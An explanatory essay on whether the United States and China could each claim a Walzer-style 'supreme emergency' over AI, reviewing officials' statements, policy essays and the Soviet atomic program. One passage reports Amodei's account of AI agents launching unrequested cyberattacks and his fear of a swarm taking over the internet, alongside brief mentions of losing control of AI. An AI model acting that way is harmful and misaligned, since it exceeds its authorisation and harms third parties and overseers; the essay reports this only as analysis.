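# When the United States and China both claim a national emergency over AI

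## What is a supreme emergency, and what changes when both rivals claim one?

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer uses the term supreme emergency for an imminent and horrifying danger to a community's survival and deepest values. He thinks a government facing one may override moral limits that otherwise bind it. Some writers on artificial intelligence describe a danger of about that size. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, and fear that a hostile state will build it first. If its first owner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival, then the United States and China each endanger the other by trying to build it. Each government could then make an emergency claim, arguing that the rival's program threatens its survival and so permits it to do what would otherwise be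 wrong. When both make the claim sincerely, they are in a mutual emergency. It is disputed whether both can be right, and what use the permission is if both have it.

### Why the danger runs both ways

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an influential American version of the argument in June 2024. In *The free world must prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would bring decisive economic and military advantage and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

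Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind arguments of this kind. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, is feasible soon. The second is that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage. The third is that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage. The fourth is that some other actor is racing to build AGI, or probably will. A planner in Beijing can accept all four, with the United States as the rival.

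*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that nuclear powers deter one another because each could still retaliate after an attack, so a superintelligence that gave one country a decisive military advantage would have to take that ability away from its rivals. China and Russia would therefore be rational to see an American project that could plausibly do this as an existential threat, one that might even warrant a pre-emptive attack on American data centers and chip factories. If Washington should race because superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage, then Beijing has reason to be alarmed by the same prospect.

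The premise is open to doubt. Katzke and Futerman note that it requires a very rapid leap in military capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports two other objections. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. These doubts weaken both countries' claims, but Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

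### Walzer's doctrine

Winston Churchill coined the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939, when, as head of the Admiralty, he argued for mining the waters of neutral Norway, through which Germany shipped iron ore. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, calls this "rhetorical heightening" and considers the term misapplied. Britain was not yet close to defeat, and when its navy laid the mines in April 1940, the cabinet was hoping for a quick victory.

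For Walzer, a supreme emergency requires a danger that is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Soldiers and statesmen say that their backs are to the wall whenever they are losing, so Walzer asks what losing would bring. It could bring anything from a minor change of borders, an indemnity or a loss of face to the exile or murder of millions. Only disasters toward the worse end of that range qualify. Even then, a state may not attack the innocent while it has other ways to fight and win.

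Walzer is inclined to think that a danger to a single nation can be a supreme emergency, though "not without hesitation and worry". He admits that he cannot fully explain why a community may do what a person defending his own life may not, and relies instead on the thought that a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether the relevant stake is the extinction of a society or of a whole civilization. If a society is enough, the United States and China can each appeal to their own survival. Otherwise, each must show that the other's victory would ruin far more than one country.

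Walzer's one clear case of a supreme emergency is Britain between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. Bomber Command was Britain's only offensive weapon. Its planes could fly effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The smallest target they could reasonably aim at was a fairly large city. The government chose to bomb cities late in 1940, and by early 1942 its orders specified built-up areas as the aiming points and excluded dockyards and aircraft factories. Over the war, the policy killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

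Walzer describes the choice as wagering a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil". He defends the early bombing only if the leader has studied the case closely, taken the best advice available and looked for alternatives, and if the leader's perception of the danger is "not hysterical or self-serving".

The supreme emergency defense holds only while the danger lasts. By July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. Most of the German civilians whom the bombing killed died after the defense had ceased to apply. Defenders of the bombing argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer answers that how quickly a war is won, and how many lives are lost in winning it, is a different matter from survival.

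Walzer also objects that the case for Hiroshima relied on a danger the Americans had created. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, argued that the atomic bomb averted a far greater slaughter. But the Americans themselves would have carried out that slaughter, by invading Japan or burning more of its cities to force the unconditional surrender they demanded. In 1940, by contrast, the British could say that if they did not bomb, the Nazis would win and do something monstrous. Walzer judged that Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" and that the United States owed the Japanese people an attempt at negotiation first. A state that cites a danger its own AI program helped create should expect the same scrutiny.

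Walzer holds that a leader who justifiably overrides people's rights in a supreme emergency still breaks a rule rather than making a new one. The victims' rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", so the leader is guilty even though he had to act. After the war Britain gave Arthur Harris, the chief of Bomber Command, no peerage, and Westminster Abbey had a plaque for the dead of Fighter Command but none for the bomber crews. Walzer finds this cruel but prefers it to celebration. He returned to the subject in *Emergency Ethics*, a 1988 lecture at the US Air Force Academy. A review in Dissent quotes his formula that emergencies make "great immoralities morally possible", though they remain immoralities.

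Critics doubt that the exception can stay so small. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), objects that it contradicts Walzer's own theory of rights, weakens the protection of civilians, and rests on the fiction that Britain stood alone in 1940, when it had substantial help from Australia, Canada and India. He also denies that attacking civilians is ever strategically necessary. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, replies that the doctrine is tightly limited and fits Walzer's wider views. Even if so, it may be hard to apply, because a frightened government has to judge whether the conditions hold. Bellamy observes that in wartime every nation believes it is facing a supreme danger.

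### What the claim would permit in an AI race

Assume, for the sake of argument, that a doctrine made for war can apply to a technology program. An emergency claim matters only where an act would otherwise be wrong. A government that buys more chips or trains more engineers needs no exception. It might need one for any of these:

- Skipping safety tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing as a refusal to accept rules that slow one's own program, and as a willingness to trade some safety for speed.
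- Imposing catastrophic risk on other countries. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether. Much of that risk would fall on people whose governments are not in the race.
- Sabotaging the rival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, summarizes a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would fear for their survival and launch cyberattacks on foreign data centers, or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure.
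- Coercing companies and workers. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an imagined future history published by the US Marine Corps University, has Washington announce emergency powers to seize OpenAI in 2027, the year of a Chinese breakthrough. A government might also forbid engineers to quit or to speak.

Most of these differ from the bombing of cities in intent, since Bomber Command aimed at civilians and a laboratory that skips a test intends no one's death. Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that this difference matters less than Walzer thinks, because leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to proceed in a way that they foresee will kill innocent people. If Neu is right, a gamble with a dangerous system can require the same kind of justification as an air raid. Bellamy points out that Walzer, too, does not excuse soldiers merely because they meant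 no harm, and requires them to accept risks to themselves to reduce the danger to civilians.

Imminence is the harder condition to apply to AI. The system that would confer the advantage does not yet exist, and expert forecasts of its arrival have changed quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 specialists who gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A rival that wants to prevent a decisive advantage must act before the other side's program succeeds, so its last chance to act may come while the danger is still a forecast. Governments claiming an emergency will be tempted to treat the closing of that chance as imminence. But in the preface he added in 2006, arguing against the Iraq war, Walzer wrote that states must respond to the evil that others are doing, not to the evil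 of which they are capable. A decisive strategic advantage is a capability, and its owner might not use it to enslave or massacre anyone. Walzer does say, however, in discussing nuclear deterrence, that no nation can tolerate being at the mercy of a great power willing to menace the world.

### Legal and moral emergencies

A legal national emergency is different from a supreme emergency. In the United States, the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare a national emergency and so activate powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, such as the power to block foreign transactions. The declaration determines what officials may do under domestic law, but it does not show that a danger is close or horrifying. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades, a situation very unlike Britain's in 1940.

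A country could also face a supreme emergency in the moral sense before its legislature had passed any statute to deal with it. A government with full statutory power to seize a laboratory or waive a safety rule could still wrong the people it endangers. The emergency claims discussed here are moral claims, regardless of what a president or a party congress has declared.

### Three senses in which both may be in an emergency

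"Both are in an emergency" can mean that both countries face a real danger, that both reasonably believe they do, or only that both sincerely believe they do. Suppose the United States and China are each deciding whether to skip a six-month safety test on a system that could kill people anywhere in the world if it escaped control.

Suppose first that the dangers are real, and that each country is months away from a system that would disarm the other and has leaders who would use it to destroy the other's independence. Only one can finish first, but both can be in danger until then. The moral question is whether either may put the rest of the world at risk to save itself, and whether both can have that permission at the same time.

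In another version of the case, both programs have stalled, but competent intelligence services on each side report that the other is close. Neither country is in the danger it fears, so skipping the test would put everyone else at risk for no benefit. The question is whether leaders who skip it because of a careful mistake act permissibly or are only less blameworthy, and how hard they must work to check the reports. Walzer leans toward calling the act permissible. He grants that a leader who wagers well may never learn whether the crime was necessary, but says the leader must wager anyway.

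Finally, suppose officials in both capitals sincerely believe poorly supported reports because doing so protects their budgets, and nobody asks for a second opinion. Walzer rules out self-serving perceptions, so their beliefs don't establish a supreme emergency. Their sincerity explains their actions but doesn't permit them. Each side must still plan around what the other believes, even if that belief is badly founded. One side may also face a real danger while the other holds a convenient belief.

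The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb are the closest example of a reasonable belief in a supreme emergency. Many were refugees from Europe, and they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress, but the American program continued. Walzer writes that the discovery ended "their own supreme emergency", which implies they had been in one even though no German bomb was near. Albert Einstein said that had he known, he "would never have lifted a finger".

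## Do the United States and China each claim an emergency over the other's AI?

An emergency claim has two parts: survival is in danger, and the danger permits doing wrong. Many statements about AI contain only the first part. Others cite a smaller danger to defend a lawful measure such as an export control. These are national security claims, which governments make about many things. Others express only a wish to win, which is ordinary competition. By this standard, a few American remarks, most of them from 2026, come close to an emergency claim. Chinese officials have not come as close in public.

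### The American legal emergency

The United States declared a national emergency over Chinese progress in AI on August 9, 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Federal Register, 2023). He found that "countries of concern" were acquiring the world's most advanced technologies "for the purposes of achieving military dominance". He singled out semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and warned that they could lead to more sophisticated weapons and broken codes. The order names China only in an annex, along with Hong Kong and Macau. A Treasury text reposted by the American Economic Association states more directly that the aim was to keep American money from helping China make these technologies for itself.

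Biden called the Chinese advances "an unusual and extraordinary threat". The phrase comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires a president to find such a threat before using its powers, so it is weak evidence that Biden thought the country's survival was at stake. His remedy was modest. He told the Treasury to make Americans report some investments in Chinese technology companies and to prohibit others, with civil penalties for violations and exemptions for deals in the national interest. Restricting investment needs no moral exception, so the order is a national security claim.

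President Trump continued the emergency in August 2025 and again on August 3, 2026, for one more year, giving much the same reasons as Biden's order (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency*, 2026). In October 2026 the Treasury moved to widen the curbs. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cover AI, chip and biotech deals in China and Russia. Two presidents from different parties have backed the policy, but the renewals, like those of the long-running emergency over Iran, are weak evidence of how alarmed either president was. A June 2026 list from the Brennan Center (2026) includes past emergencies over Libya, Panama and Iraq. In August 2026 Trump declared another emergency, over foreign equipment for the power grid. *Electric system equipment imports from some countries prohibited* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg,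 a trade law firm) notes that he gave the growth of AI and data centers as one reason the threat had become more acute.

### American talk of survival

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created, went beyond investment and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The original Manhattan Project was a crash program, a state project given overriding priority in money, labor and secrecy to get a technology as fast as possible. The commission wanted multiyear government contracts for AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their suppliers. Trump borrowed the comparison in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to scientific research. Neither the commission nor Trump asked for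 permission to do anything wrong, but the commission did make a national security claim in wartime language.

Part of the American case is that China could steal any lead the United States builds. Lohn (2026), testifying to the same commission in April, traced Chinese hacking from the Titan Rain attacks on defense contractors more than twenty years ago to the theft of technology companies' secrets in 2009. He recalled the hope that China might stop using cyberespionage for commercial gain when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met, and said he now heard less optimism. His evidence supports tighter security at American laboratories and gives Americans a reason to fear a Chinese program even if it is behind their own.

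Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the free world is still the fullest American statement of the emergency argument. He thinks superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sending swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and mass-producing interceptors. If America and its allies lose, he writes in *Situational Awareness*, "we risk it all". He less clearly argues that this threat justifies racing ahead despite the safety risks. He wants the United States to have a long enough lead to stop for safety work, perhaps for six months at a critical point. He expects that a country only two months ahead would race "no holds barred", which he regards as a disaster to avoid. But he also calls a safety treaty "fanciful", at least while the race is close, so a government that accepted his premises would have little choice in a close race but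 to keep going and accept the risk. He was also writing as a private citizen, who can urge a government to claim an emergency but can't claim one on its behalf.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the government, has come closest to claiming an emergency. In May 2026 he said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, and that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if it won. Taken literally, that last remark is a claim about national survival.

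It is less clear what Bessent wanted the danger to justify. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) sets his September remarks beside a domestic dispute over data centers, which state lawmakers have begun to restrict because of their electricity use, water use and noise. According to the article, Trump has issued similar warnings, aimed largely at people who want to limit data centers or slow AI down. Overruling local objections to a data center may be bad policy, but it isn't ordinarily immoral. Bessent has claimed a danger, which is the first half of an emergency claim, but has used it to support an ordinary political argument. His May remark also came while American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails in Beijing.

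Trump's best-known statement on the subject is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which he posted on Truth Social in September 2026, the week after Amodei published his call to slow down. He also insisted that the United States was already leading China and everyone else. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, welcomed Trump's line as a reason not to slow down. Trump is the one person who could act on an emergency claim, but he named no danger to the country's survival, so his statement is ordinary talk of competition.

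Members of Congress have used stronger images with no more detail. In June 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of AI, in an article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). A year earlier, a speaker at a House hearing made a national security claim, describing "a new Cold War" with AI at its center and suggesting that the leader in AI might determine the future balance of power, according to the U.S. Congress transcript (2025). In September 2025 the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said that the country still needed a "metric for winning", as Axios reported in *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Until officials settle what winning means, they will have trouble showing that losing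 would be a catastrophe of the size Walzer requires.

### A call to slow down, with a limit

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that addresses the dangers of both unsafe AI and Chinese AI. Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He writes that AI has begun to speed up AI research, and that in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet. He proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian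 ones.

Amodei also thinks companies in democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party allows, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects Chinese projects to run risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects kept control of their systems, he writes, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

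Suppose that making the next generation of AI safe took two years and that the American lead was six months. Without an agreement with China, Amodei's limit would have American companies go ahead with eighteen months of safety work undone. The danger from China would then justify a risk to the whole world that, by his own account, companies should not otherwise take. An emergency claim works the same way, although Amodei doesn't use the term and asks for no exemption from morality. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but also that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe differently. Someone making a full emergency claim would continue even if they believed that AI could not be built safely.

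Bauschard objects that Amodei asserts the Chinese danger more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, robotics or the use of AI in factories without leading in all of them. Drones also require minerals, energy, factories and trained units, so a better model doesn't produce military domination by itself. This criticism is fair, and it applies to Bessent too. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This charge is weaker, because Amodei argues that China might either lose control of its systems or keep control and use them.

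### What Chinese leaders say

China's leaders also describe AI as a field of international rivalry. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a development plan that called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. At another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, he spoke of unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software, so that China could control the systems its AI depends on. Most of these statements are about competition, but the demand for self-reliance is a national security claim.

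Military writers are blunter. China's 2019 defense white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm, warned that a country that did not disrupt would be disrupted. His warning was about falling behind in weapons, not about superintelligence, and an American general could have given the same one.

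In the party's national security policy, AI is mostly something for the state to keep under control. At a May 2023 meeting, the Central National Security Commission, which Xi chairs, told officials to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios and called for better governance of AI security. The official summary doesn't connect the extreme scenarios to a foreign AI program. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee promised a system for supervising AI safety. The promise is in the national security chapter of a long reform plan, near passages on food and drug safety and disaster response.

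China has objected more sharply to American chip controls. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, China's Foreign Ministry accused it of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. That November he told Biden that holding back Chinese technology deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. These are serious grievances, but they concern China's growth and standing rather than its survival.

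China has also adopted controls and justified them by national security, in claims that closely resemble the American ones. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip restrictions, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. New rare-earth rules in October 2025 required case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses. The following month China suspended both the metals ban and the October rules for about a year as part of a trade truce. Its willingness to bargain with these controls suggests that it did not think its survival depended on them.

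China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay by calling his warning "fearmongering", as the Associated Press reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), about two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington. By using that word, the ministry denied that Chinese AI is dangerous but did not claim that American AI threatens China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik carried similar criticism in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), which it tagged with the name of Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper.

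Chinese strategists have published a good deal about military AI and dependence on foreign chips, but much less about what an American monopoly on superintelligence would mean for their country. The argument that such a monopoly would deprive China of its nuclear deterrent comes mainly from Western writers such as Katzke and Futerman, as does the prediction of how Beijing would respond. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed American companies were close to AGI. For now, foreigners are making China's emergency claim on its behalf. The claim's absence from Chinese publications is only modest evidence about what Chinese leaders think, because the party controls what strategists may publish and a government planning for such a threat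 might not want to reveal it.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Much of the American case assumes that China is trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues doubt it. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they write that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

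Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is already racing to gain lasting global power through AI. He does not say that superintelligence is impossible or that a lead in it would be harmless. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading actor consolidate its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power.

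Some of China's behavior supports him. In August 2025 the State Council launched an "AI Plus" policy, which set targets for spreading AI through industry, services and government. Its main purpose was not to build the world's most capable system. Leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have also released models for anyone to download, whereas a crash program would keep its results secret. When officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, they put domestic chipmakers ahead of the short-term needs of domestic AI laboratories. That choice makes much more sense for a government preparing for a contest of many years than for one that expects a winner within two.

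The best evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology group Alibaba, had made AGI the company's main objective. In September 2025 Wu described artificial superintelligence as the eventual goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was pursuing AGI and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025 Xi included him in a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs. According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Anthropic told Washington in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, that is, by training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones.

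These facts show that some Chinese companies are aiming at superintelligence, as American companies are, but not that the Chinese state has made it an overriding priority. A state can, however, take over a company's project quickly once it decides that the project matters. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the Communist Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI, and he based his case on what it would do once it did. On the public evidence, China is competing hard in AI generally, but nobody has shown that its government is running a crash program to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues add that talk of a race may itself push China into one.

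Whether China is racing matters much more for the American claim than for a Chinese one. If China isn't racing, the United States has less reason to fear that waiting six months would let China win, and Amodei's limit would allow a longer slowdown. But an American superintelligence would still endanger China, and American companies are openly trying to build one whether or not China is.

### Who gains from the claims

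Walzer would not accept a self-serving perception of danger, so the interests behind these claims matter. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat, though they allow that some lobbyists believe what they say. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", both of which would benefit Meta, where he is chief executive.

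Anthropic would benefit too, because export controls on chips hold back its Chinese competitors and rules against distillation protect its product. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to advanced chips the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might preserve its lead. But Amodei also asked for outside evaluators and limits that would bind his own company, and commercial interest explains those requests less well than it explains his proposals on chips.

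Warning about Chinese AI gives American officials an argument against regulation, including state restrictions on data centers. Other Americans profit from playing the danger down. Nvidia, for example, earns more if Washington lets it sell advanced chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for such sales.

The incentives in China are similar. Domestic chipmakers such as Huawei gain customers when the government warns against foreign chips, AI laboratories gain public money from talk of self-reliance, and security agencies gain authority. The Foreign Ministry has an interest in denying that there is a race, because the denial weakens the American case for export controls. A reader who discounts Anthropic's warning because of its interests should discount the ministry's denial for the same reason. These interests do not show that any claim is false, but they are a reason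 to look for evidence that the claimant did not supply. What each government has been willing to give up is some of the best such evidence.

Judged that way, neither government has behaved as though its survival were at stake in the next year or two. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. One condition was that the US government receive a quarter of the revenue. They also report that in early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting office targeted for dismissal a group that included most federal employees working on AI. China has turned chips away and traded away its own controls. A government can be both frightened and disorganized, or frightened of something ten years off. Still, this conduct makes it hard to believe that either government thinks, as Britain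 did in Walzer's account of 1940, that the danger is close and that everything depends on meeting it.

### How much of the mutual emergency is real

Both governments sincerely treat the other's technology as a security problem, and both have imposed controls because of it. But only parts of the emergency claim have been made, nearly all by Americans. Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe dangers large enough to support the claim, and Bessent has used the language of emergency, but no American official has publicly argued that a Chinese lead would permit the United States to do what morality forbids. No Chinese leader has publicly claimed even that American superintelligence would be a danger on that scale.

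The United States talks more about survival than China does, but at present it has the weaker factual case for an emergency. It is ahead in AI, its government has announced that it seeks "global AI dominance", and an influential American essay explains how superintelligence could defeat an adversary's nuclear forces. If a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a Chinese planner has more immediate cause for alarm than an American one. There is a separate dispute over whether the character of the two governments changes that comparison.

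A full mutual emergency is therefore still hypothetical, but it would not take much to bring one about. Chinese leaders would have to accept what many American writers already tell them about superintelligence, and officials in both countries, who now cite the danger to justify data centers and export rules, would have to start citing it to justify skipping tests or committing sabotage. Chinese leaders could change their minds in private, and Washington might learn of it late.

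## Was the Soviet crash atomic program a mirror of the American one?

The United States built an atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, and the Soviet Union built one between 1945 and 1949, each in a secret crash program driven by fear that a dangerous government would otherwise have the weapon alone. The two programs are the closest historical precedent for a mutual emergency, and Americans who want a Manhattan Project for AI already invoke the American one. But the American program began as a response to Germany, while the Soviet crash program was a response to the United States. The emergency became mutual only in the winter of 1949–50, when both countries turned to the hydrogen bomb.

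| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First official step | Uranium committee, October 1939 | Stalin's order for a feasibility study, September 1942 |
| Crash program begins | 1942 | August 20, 1945 |
| First reactor runs | December 2, 1942 | December 25, 1946 |
| First atomic test | July 16, 1945 | August 29, 1949 |
| Decision to pursue a hydrogen bomb | January 31, 1950 | Late February 1950 |
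| First thermonuclear test | November 1952 | August 1953 |

### Two programs side by side

News of fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, spread in early 1939. Physicists in several countries saw that it might be used to make a bomb. Paul Harteck, a physicist in Hamburg, told the German military that the first country to use it would have "an unsurpassable advantage over others", according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Leo Szilard, one of the refugee scientists who feared Germany would gain that advantage, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a warning to President Roosevelt, who set up a uranium committee that October.

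The American work stayed small until July 1941, when a British government committee reported that twenty-five pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb and that building one might take two or three years. Roosevelt heard about the report in October 1941. The US Army took over the project in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, most of them building and running the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium.

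The British report also reached Moscow in October 1941, through a spy, but nobody there acted on it. David Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb, attributes this partly to the German advance on Moscow, which made a weapon three years away no use, and partly to Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, who suspected the report was a plant (*David Holloway’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Stalin ordered a study of a uranium bomb only in September 1942. The resulting laboratory, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, had a staff of 100 in 1944, including support workers (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, 2025). In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more people.

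Soviet intelligence knew a great deal about the American bomb by then. The USSR NKGB's *Letter from the USSR People's Commissar for State Security* (1945), dated July 10, reported to Beria that the first test was due that month. It described a five-kilogram plutonium sphere, its aluminum casing and the explosive around it, though its estimate of the yield was too low by a factor of three or four. Stalin's government therefore had detailed warning of the American program for months without making its own a priority.

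Hiroshima changed that within two weeks. On August 20, 1945, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria at the head of a nine-man Special Committee, with a new directorate below it to run the laboratories and factories. Its decree barred every other organization from interfering or asking for information without permission. It also ordered the exploitation of uranium deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and elsewhere, and assigned Beria to organize more spying on foreign atomic work.

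Stalin then gave the project whatever it needed. At a Kremlin meeting in January 1946, he said that the work should go ahead "on a Russian scale" and that there was no need to look for the cheapest methods, according to *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov 1946). By 1951 the program involved more than 600,000 people, according to official figures cited by Holloway. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany. The total is not directly comparable with the American one, which leaves out the miners in the Belgian Congo who dug much of the Manhattan Project's uranium.

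Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947. Problems with the plutonium reactor and uranium enrichment delayed it until August 1949, which was still alarmingly early for Americans. According to the foreword to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, American strategy after the war assumed that a Soviet bomb was about a decade away.

### The American program after the German danger ended

In late 1944, news that Germany had no serious bomb program removed the original reason for the American one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, is known as the one scientist who then left on principle. In *Rotblat Account*, he says he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then losing thousands of soldiers a day against Germany. When he learned that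 the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

The story is probably more complicated than that. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was in a dispute with Britain over French scientists who wanted to go home and see a Communist colleague, and the head of the British mission had reason to simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British. Rotblat also had a wife trapped in Poland, and he himself warned that he had left personal matters out of his account. He described Groves's dinner remark forty years later, giving only the sense of it, and he had stayed eight months after hearing it. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible but a little "too perfect". Groves did say something close to it under oath in 1954, when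 he testified that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis.

Whatever Rotblat's motives, hardly anyone followed him, and he gives several reasons why. Many colleagues were curious to see whether the theory would work. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. CERN Courier also finds it remarkable how few people in the laboratory questioned continuing the work, given that Germany was close to defeat and Japan was known to lack the means to build a bomb.

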